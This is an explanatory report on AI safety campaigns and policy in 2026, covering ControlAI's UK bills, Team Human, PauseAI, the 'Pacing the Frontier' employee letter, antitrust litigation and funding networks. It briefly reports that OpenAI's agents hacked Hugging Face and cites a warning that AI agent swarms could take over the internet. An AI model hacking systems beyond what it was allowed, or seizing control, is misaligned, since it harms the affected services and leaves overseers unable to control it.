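In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale damage to infrastructure or human life. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

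On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill for a full ban. ControlAI wrote that bill too, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. It would also restrict work leading up to it, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. The draft defines superintelligence partly by its ability to make human authorities ineffective.

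It is a private member's bill, meaning an individual MP introduced it without the government's backing. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills rarely become law and MPs often use them to raise awareness. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

The government's position moved much less. When ControlAI passed 100 supporters, the responsible department told The Epoch Times that existing rules already regulate AI and that its position "has not changed". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a July 2026 exchange in the Lords in which a minister answered a question by pointing to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. The questioner replied that the institute cannot compel companies to do anything. Britain's new prime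 minister has since given the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings, which Berger welcomed. This raises AI's standing within the government but does not commit the government to ControlAI's demands.

Andrea Miotti (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group's work also led to Canadian parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, where he, MIRI's Malo Bourgon and Max Tegmark testified.

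The link to legislation in the United States is weaker. Miotti wrote for LBC that ControlAI had shared a draft ban with congressional offices of both parties. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their own bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* does not connect it to ControlAI. The bill also differs from ControlAI's draft, which Miotti says would let other AI development continue. It would pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations.

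### Team Human and its 300 million subscriptions

Team Human asks the public to sign a two-sentence statement. Signers agree that AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it" and join experts in calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz founded the campaign, according to Diario TI (2026).

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* sets out a more specific plan. Governments would track the specialised chips that frontier AI needs, restrict how and when companies build new systems, and set up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The page also endorses the conditional ban in FLI's Statement on Superintelligence. People who sign the two sentences have not agreed to any of this, so a legislator could fairly read their signatures as support for a much weaker agreement.

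Campaigners disagree even about slowing AI development. Team Human's page links to ControlAI's statement as a sign that legislators are starting to pay attention, but Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He is right if nobody ever learns to control superintelligence, but a slowdown helps if researchers might learn how with more time.

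The campaign advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers. Mark Rober, a former engineer who makes science videos, accounts for 83.1 million of these, and the animation studio Kurzgesagt for 25.6 million. The number of individual people is smaller, because someone who subscribes to Rober, Kurzgesagt and MinuteEarth is counted three times.

Subscribers have also not agreed to anything, so the subscription count measures only how many people the campaign might reach. Measuring how many it persuaded would require the signature count. Many subscribers never see a given video, some no longer use their accounts, and several of the channels have young audiences who cannot vote. Even if only one subscription in 1,000 led to a signature, Team Human would have 300,000 signatures, more than twice as many as FLI lists for its superintelligence statement. At one in 100,000, it would have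 3,000.

Neither Team Human's page nor the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) press release of 8 October gives the number of signatures that have reached legislators. CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to legislators in Washington and Brussels during the autumn, but it had not yet done so when the release came out, so no signatures were then known to have reached a legislator. The sign-up form also asks for a postal code so that the campaign can send each signature to the signer's local representative.

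### Who pays the creators

Team Human's page describes the movement as led by "your favorite creators". CAIS describes its own part as "support", but in the same press release it lists Team Human as one of three initiatives it launched that week. The other two were a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes and a retreat for actors, creators and media executives. CAIS's role therefore seems larger than the page suggests, although the page does say that CAIS will deliver the signatures.

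Team Human states that no creator received money for joining. According to Diario TI, it also acknowledges that CAIS separately sponsors videos about AI safety, which creators must label as sponsored. Even if no creator was paid to join, one who has had a sponsorship, or hopes for one, has a financial reason to stay on good terms with CAIS. Viewers could judge this better if CAIS published which participants it had sponsored and for how much. Diario TI gives neither names nor amounts.

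ControlAI also works with creators. In its impact report, it counts 14 videos with channels that total more than 20 million subscribers, but does not state whether it paid for them.

The AI industry's allies have used the same method less openly. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning about Chinese AI. The client was Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Lorenz learned of the campaign because someone offered her money to take part. Staff at one agency told her the aim was to shift public debate subtly. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the suggested topics included jobs, data privacy and national security.

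Obsolete, whose author is a critic of the industry, reports that Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, connected Build American AI to two X accounts that posed as opponents of each other. One mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of those people and posted violent messages. If the connection is right, this was an especially harmful form of astroturfing, which is paid advocacy disguised as spontaneous opinion.

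CAIS was more open than Build American AI, because it announced its support for Team Human and the campaign acknowledged the sponsorships before a reporter uncovered them. The two groups differ less in what they disclose about their original donors. Build American AI's director reportedly named OpenAI as a funder, but OpenAI denies this and the public cannot easily check. US law does not require CAIS to publish its donors' names either.

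### Choosing the message

Campaigners can use randomised experiments, like the Zurich ones on extinction headlines, to test a message before they spend money on it. In its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the British research group Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants for experiments with eight groups each, which is cheap compared with a national advertising campaign.

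Social Change Lab published a larger test in March 2026. Its researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. They combined the answers into an index on which environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

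The scores rank the messages against one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that the extinction message moved 14 percent of readers. Like the Zurich experiments, the test measured only the effect of a single reading, and it covered one country. News can also shift the answers. Concern about children rose in the week when sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok dominated the headlines. The study had no separate message about children and AI companions, which might have scored well.

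*From catastrophic to concrete*, in which Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages and got similar results, suggests one reason. People tend to underestimate compounding growth, so they find it hard to believe that a clumsy chatbot could have a dangerous successor within a few years.

ControlAI's experience, which seems to contradict these results, involved a different audience and a different request. A legislator who signs after an hour with two well-prepared advocates has had objections answered and gives up little time by signing, while a member of the public deciding whether to march after reading a few paragraphs has had no objections answered and would give up more time. ControlAI has also never tested its choice to use the word "extinction". To do so, it would need to offer half of the legislators a statement without the word and compare how often each half signed.

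### May campaigners lead with something else?

If extinction moves the public least, campaigners worried about it have a reason to talk about jobs or children instead. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First supports this approach in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centres symptoms of one problem, which is that a few unaccountable executives have too much power. He argues that Congress will pass some kind of AI law and that the groups that turn out in large numbers will shape it.

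The commentator Anton Leicht replies that a movement built on everyone's grievances will eventually drop existential risk, the concern it was built to address. A ban on data centres or a child-safety law can win popular support without making frontier AI safer. Leicht also fears that a clumsy popular movement would make the field lose its reputation for expertise. That seems a real danger for groups whose access to officials depends on technical advice, and a smaller one for PauseAI, which has less of that access.

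García Martínez advises campaigners never to change their message to please a particular party, because legislators talk to one another and will notice. Campaigners can still choose what to emphasize without being deceptive. One who fears extinction and also worries about jobs may reasonably talk to a union about jobs, provided that the proposed law would help workers and the campaigner doesn't hide the larger aim. But campaigners are using workers if they back a law for them only because it might slow AI and keep quiet about that reason.

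Team Human meets part of this standard, since its page openly mentions human extinction alongside scams, deepfakes and children. But some creators' reasons for signing don't fit its demand well. Jenny Hoyos signed to fight misinformation, but existing models can already produce it in any quantity, and slowing the next generation would not stop them. Lindsay Nikole signed partly to protect the environment, which a slowdown might help if companies then built fewer data centres.

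### Protests about extinction and about data centres

PauseAI's largest protest so far drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. The following month, according to Transformer, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined Stop the AI Race, a separate march in San Francisco where PauseAI's US founder, Holly Elmore, spoke. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project collapsed. Opponents of data centres have formed more than 800 community groups in 49 US states.

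Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a march, so the 1,800 signatures and 300 marchers are not directly comparable. Turnout at public meetings is a closer comparison, and some towns have had to move meetings about data centres outdoors to fit everyone in. Campaigns against data centres also have advantages that PauseAI cannot copy. Residents can see the site and expect higher water and power bills, and a local council can refuse permission for a data centre but cannot stop the development of superintelligence.

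For the same reason, a local victory does little for PauseAI's cause. A company that loses a site in Pennsylvania can look for one elsewhere, and most of the residents were defending their town and had no view on frontier AI. Enough refusals could slow the industry by making computing power scarcer, but residents who only wanted the building somewhere else would have no reason to keep campaigning once it moved.

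Warning a mass audience about extinction also carries risks. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer argues that organised politics gives frightened people a better alternative to violence, and notes that decades of climate activism have not produced a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. That is reassuring about movements in general, but campaigners who tell people that a few named companies may kill everyone still need to be careful not to seem to invite violence.

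PauseAI has also had some influence outside its protests. Two months before the London march, an MP opened a Commons debate on AI by thanking two PauseAI representatives for helping to prepare it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025).

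## The 2026 letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the leading developers may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow them all down. The signers therefore asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

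### Preparing to slow down

The signers asked for the means to slow AI development to be built, not for a slowdown now. That is the second step on the scale of demands described earlier, well short of a pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". Some coverage missed the distinction. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

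The letter names no particular tool. Zvi Mowshowitz collected several suggestions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants companies to start by disclosing more about their training runs and how they use new models internally. The policy researcher Tim Fist wants more expertise inside government and stricter enforcement of the limits on chip exports. Malo Bourgon of MIRI pointed to research showing that someone with enough information about the original run can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector could presumably detect a false report by rerunning a small sample of the company's reported work and comparing the numbers. Methods like this take time to develop, so there is good reason to start before anyone needs them.

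### How the wording widened support

Mowshowitz thinks three choices made the letter easy to sign. Its drafters separated preparing to slow down from actually slowing down. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown". They also did not fully describe what might go wrong, so signers did not have to agree about extinction.

The signers' comments support him, since the three quoted here would probably not have signed the same call for a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence,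 warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

In 2025, Dean Ball objected that the Statement on Superintelligence gave no details on how to carry out a moratorium. He has since joined OpenAI, and he signed the 2026 letter because, whether or not a slowdown ever becomes necessary, "we need a plan for *how* we will do it".

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the letter clause by clause and called it progress, but "a far cry from real candor". He disliked the phrase "emerging risks" because a signer could mean the end of humanity by it while a reader thought of today's security failures. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with the substance but thought many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". Yudkowsky and Koppel disagreed in a similar way over the 2023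 pause letter, although this time the milder side no longer asked for a pause.

### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list posted on the software site GitHub, gives 1,134 signers on the first day, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and later rose to 1,386.

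Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was the most senior signer on the first day. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines also signed, and Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, joined later. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis are not among the names at the top of the list. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

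Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's employees who signed on the first evening by dividing the company's signatures by the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

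LinkedIn figures are rough, and some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind. Most employees did not sign, but this is weak evidence that they opposed the letter, because it had been public for only a day and some may never have seen it. The signers include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers.

The shares follow the companies' own positions. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reports that Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society". Meta was divided. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

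An employee whose chief executive has already signed takes little risk by signing too, and may feel some pressure to do so. The 2024 employee letter supporting SB 1047 was better evidence of conviction, because some of its signers were contradicting their employers. The 2026 letter better shows what well-informed people expect, since more than a thousand people, many of them doing the research in question, signed the claim that automated AI research may be near.

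### Who organised it

Employees circulated the letter before publication, according to Metz and Ghaffary. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters story, reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported the letter, and The Decoder says that both helped to organise it. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). None of these reports identifies who had the idea or wrote the first draft, or explains what the nonprofits did.

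An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had decided his pseudonym was "cooler".

"Employee letter" is a fair name because staff signed it, but it was not a revolt, since one company helped write it and another company's chief executive signed it. OpenAI and Encode were unlikely partners because OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the year before, and a text that neither found threatening was bound to be cautious.

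### The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024

An earlier employee letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was much closer to a revolt. It appeared in June 2024, a few weeks after Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes it as part of a wave of dissent that began with their departures. OpenAI was also in trouble over agreements that discouraged former staff from criticising it, a dispute Mowshowitz followed in *OpenAI #8*.

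The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles, summarised on the website AI for Less Suffering. Companies would not use non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to report such concerns, and would let staff raise them with regulators and the public. They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

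Thirteen people signed, eight of whom had left the company they were writing about. Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there stayed anonymous. Their demands would have reduced the companies' control over their own staff, while *Pacing the Frontier* contains no demands on the companies. That probably explains much of why it has 1,386 signatures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed both letters, and Leike, now at Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

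A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. Google's cancelled Project Maven contract is another example. *Pacing the Frontier* instead addressed a government, though its signers had leverage only over their employers. Their defence is that no employer could grant the request, because an international system needs governments.

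### July to September 2026

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking of Hugging Face, and two months later the White House and six companies signed an accord on AI. The evidence that one event led to the next during those two months is much better in some cases than in others.

| Date | Event | Evidence of a link to earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face | |
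| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Partial: a few signers mention recent events, but the letter does not mention the hack |
| 5–11 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Weak: he had signed the letter |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Strong for the letter, which he had signed and whose phrase he reused; order in time only for Coxon |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree with Amodei | Strong: they were answering his essay |
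| By 14 September | President Trump rejects the warnings | Strong: he was answering the executives |
| 18 September | Subscribers sue four AI companies | Strong: they cite both the letter and the essay |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord | Mostly order in time, though Amodei had also proposed outside checks |

The letter's central idea predates the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic had argued on 4 June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and it cited its June research when it endorsed the letter. The incident probably led more employees to sign, because they saw a loss of control at one of their own companies.

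Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a post with more than 172 million views, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. All three had signed the July letter, so Soares was right that its wording concealed how frightened some signers were.

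Days later, Amodei published an essay warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. He promised to bring in outside monitors and called on companies to agree on safety standards and slow down together. He asked for more than the letter did, because he wanted the slowdown to begin. Coxon's posts may have led him to publish sooner, but he had been making similar arguments since at least June. Some of the links between these events are inferred only from their timing, so a claim that someone orchestrated the whole sequence would need further evidence for them.

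### Believing the danger but not the executives

Two days after the essay, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded to Amodei and his rivals in its *Statement* (2026). The group's director, Evan Greer, wrote that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say" but that people should believe them about the danger. She wanted Congress to pass strict rules based on advice from independent experts and affected communities, without harming open-source models or entrenching the largest companies.

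People often believe an admission and distrust the request that comes with it, so Greer's position is not necessarily inconsistent. An executive who calls his own product dangerous is more believable because the warning invites regulation and lawsuits, but he also has an obvious interest in what the regulation contains. Greer's argument is weaker if talk of danger also attracts investors, as critics of the 2023 letters claimed.

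The conservative magazine National Review was suspicious of both the warning and the remedy. In an editorial quoted by The Week, it allowed that the executives might know of troubling developments they had not revealed, but it distrusted "early movers who call for government regulation" because rules might turn Anthropic and OpenAI into protected utilities while China moved ahead. The Financial Times, by contrast, argued that the world should listen when fierce competitors say it is time to back off.

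The charge of entrenchment is hard to apply to the July letter, because a method for checking what data centres are doing doesn't protect any company's market share. The charge fits the September proposals better, because standards that the leading companies write together could easily favour them. Greer and National Review, from opposite ends of politics, both feared this.

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had a simpler objection to the letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals. That is a good argument against a long halt but a poor one against a short pause, since Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

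The economist Christian Catalini raised another objection, asking why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Amodei's essay mentioned slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily replied that a framework without China "is not quite global". The letter had asked for an international effort, and Amodei made that harder by presenting a slowdown partly as a way to beat China, whose cooperation the effort would need.

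### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which leaves subscribers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September and cite the July letter as an early sign of it.

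US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose the companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, and this made each subscription worth $5 a month less. Each subscriber would lose $30 and could claim $90. With ten million subscribers, the companies would owe $900 million.

The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

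The exception for lobbying largely protects the July letter. American courts have long held that competitors may petition the government together, even for rules that would benefit them. The signers asked for government action, so the letter can serve as background in the case but is unlikely to be illegal in itself.

Amodei's essay and the replies to it are more legally exposed. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs have a strong precedent from 1978, when the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that it banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Their case is weaker on whether there was an agreement at all. Altman's statement that "we need to pace the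 frontier" doesn't commit OpenAI to any date, speed or model, and four executives can express the same opinion in public without having made a deal.

Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. He is probably right about sharing safety methods or letting in outside evaluators, which does not limit competition much, but a joint limit on training would be legally risky. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would not stop private subscribers from suing, so a secure waiver would have to come from Congress.

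A limit that the government imposes on every company is therefore much safer for them legally, an advantage of the letter's approach that its signers hardly mentioned. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, but that course is the most likely to bring lawsuits.

### What the government did

By the time the letter appeared, the Trump administration had already suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. The drafters presented their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which Mowshowitz reads as a pitch to the White House. Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the need for pacing with officials there.

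The appeal did not persuade President Trump, who in September called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and said that whoever wins with AI wins. Vice President JD Vance told companies to stop if they thought they were building Frankenstein, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry could regulate itself. But House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI rules, and the Republican senator John Kennedy proposed that every model have a "kill switch".

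On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord covers how each company manages itself, not how fast they all develop AI, so it is closer to Johnson's self-regulation than to the letter's request and probably carries little antitrust risk.

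Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The letter asked for an international effort, but the administration's response has been domestic apart from the narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

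Congress may come closer to what some signers wanted if it passes the rules on automated AI research in Lori Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. Wolfe had asked for that kind of transparency as a first step, because voters and legislators cannot decide how fast automated research should go if only the companies know how fast it is going.

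## Who pays, and how people move between the organisations

Staff at AI companies have signed open letters to influence policy, and in 2026 some also financed candidates who wanted to regulate AI. They joined a smaller group of donors, mostly people with technology fortunes, who have funded AI safety work for about a decade.

### The largest donors

The public copies of US charities' tax returns generally leave out donors' names. But private foundations must list the grants they make, and some donors and recipients announce large gifts. The table lists large gifts that became public in one of these ways. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving.

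| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Vitalik Buterin | About $665 million in cryptocurrency | 2021 |
| MIRI | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.6 million | 2021 |
| | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million | 2020 |
| | Vitalik Buterin | $4.4 million | 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Bodies linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | $6.5 million | 2022 |
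| | Open Philanthropy | $5.2 million, then $4 million | 2022, 2023 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Open Philanthropy | $5.6 million, then $11.4 million | 2016, 2021 |

Buterin gave FLI Shiba Inu tokens then worth $665 million. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him a vast quantity without his asking. His gift was nearly twice the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to the whole field of AI safety, by the count Müller and Spielkamp cite. FLI may have received much less when it sold the tokens. Even so, the gift probably made FLI the richest of the campaigning groups, and it helps explain how FLI could afford an advertising campaign of up to $8 million.

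Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder on FLI's board, donates more widely. He reported that his donations funded about $51 million in grants in 2024, many of them through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks several advisers to estimate how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant. Software turns those estimates into a trial budget, which the advisers discuss and use to revise their numbers before Tallinn and the other donors decide. The process favours an applicant that one adviser is enthusiastic about over one that every adviser finds acceptable, so it can support groups that an ordinary committee might reject as too radical.

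CAIS received money from FTX a few months before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later went to court to get records of the payments.

Much about who funds these groups is undisclosed. MIRI did not name the donor who gave it $15.6 million. Encode, PauseAI's US branch, and ControlAI in both Britain and the United States generally do not have to name their donors. Some donors also give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The records then list that charity instead of the person who chose the recipient.

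### Donors who want different things

These donors favour different policies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI does not want governments to ban the work it was founded to do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wrote in October 2023 that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, but he was less sure whether a partial pause would help. Open Philanthropy has spent most of its AI policy money on research, think tanks and training. It made its last large grant to MIRI in 2020, when MIRI was still mainly a research institute, so the grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy supports MIRI's treaty.

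Buterin said in January 2025 that he would try legal liability first. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. FLI, built largely with his money, instead wants a prohibition that lasts until its conditions are met.

Tallinn signed the 2023 pause letter, but he had led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, invested in the same round. A lasting ban on frontier development would probably cost both men a lot of money. They might benefit from milder rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals.

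### Boards and careers

The same people often appear at the foundations, the campaign groups and the companies.

| Person | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser | Ran MIRI | Oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |
| Nick Beckstead | Made grants at Open Philanthropy, then ran FTX's charitable foundation | Runs the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of California's SB 53 |
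| Nathan Calvin | Worked for the CAIS Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047 | General counsel of Encode, which sponsored both bills |
| Andrea Miotti | Led policy work at the AI start-up Conjecture | Founded ControlAI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher at OpenAI | Leads the AI Futures Project |

Karnofsky is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. A grantmaker with this many connections to a company may find it hard to judge its rivals or critics impartially, even if nobody asks him for a favour. Some of the overlap is innocent, because few people worked on AI risk before 2022 and any new group had to hire from among them.

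Opponents of strict regulation have similar ties. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Dean Ball also worked on AI policy there before he joined OpenAI.

### The Horizon fellowships

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy had helped create it the year before and had given it nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees that handle science and technology. Others were at the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging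 Technology, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

Horizon recruits people who know a subject such as AI or biotechnology but have little experience of government. It trains them in how Washington works and introduces them to offices that want help. Each office interviews candidates, decides whom to take and supervises their work, while Horizon pays them. The arrangement appeals to a senator's office that has to write an AI bill but cannot afford a specialist.

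Critics in Politico's reporting feared that Horizon's fellows would turn Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that might gain from a licensing system that small competitors could not afford. Horizon replied that it took no positions on policy and did not direct the fellows' work. Open Philanthropy said it did not choose the fellows or their placements.

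Politico established who paid and where the fellows worked, but it did not document a fellow changing a bill on a donor's behalf. The replies are credible but incomplete, because a donor can influence an office without giving any instructions. If a foundation pays for 20 specialists and 15 of them already think extinction is the most important risk, most offices choosing freely from that group will still end up with an adviser who shares the foundation's main concern. An office with no other way to get a specialist is unlikely to hear the opposite view from its own staff.

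Congress has accepted fellows paid by outside organisations for decades. In December of that year, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The companies had a more direct financial interest in the laws those offices were drafting than Open Philanthropy did. That conflict of interest remains, although the association's long record may have made its fellows seem less controversial.

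### AI money on both sides of the 2026 elections

Fellowships cost a few million dollars. Both sides spent far more on the 2026 congressional elections, and much of each side's money came from people who build AI or invest in it.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national law in place of state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

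OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that the company neither funds nor directs the network. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Wired that he had helped set up the network, though he was no longer involved in running it. Obsolete quotes the policy strategist Dave Kasten as saying that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants". OpenAI may benefit from that impression even if its account of the funding is true.

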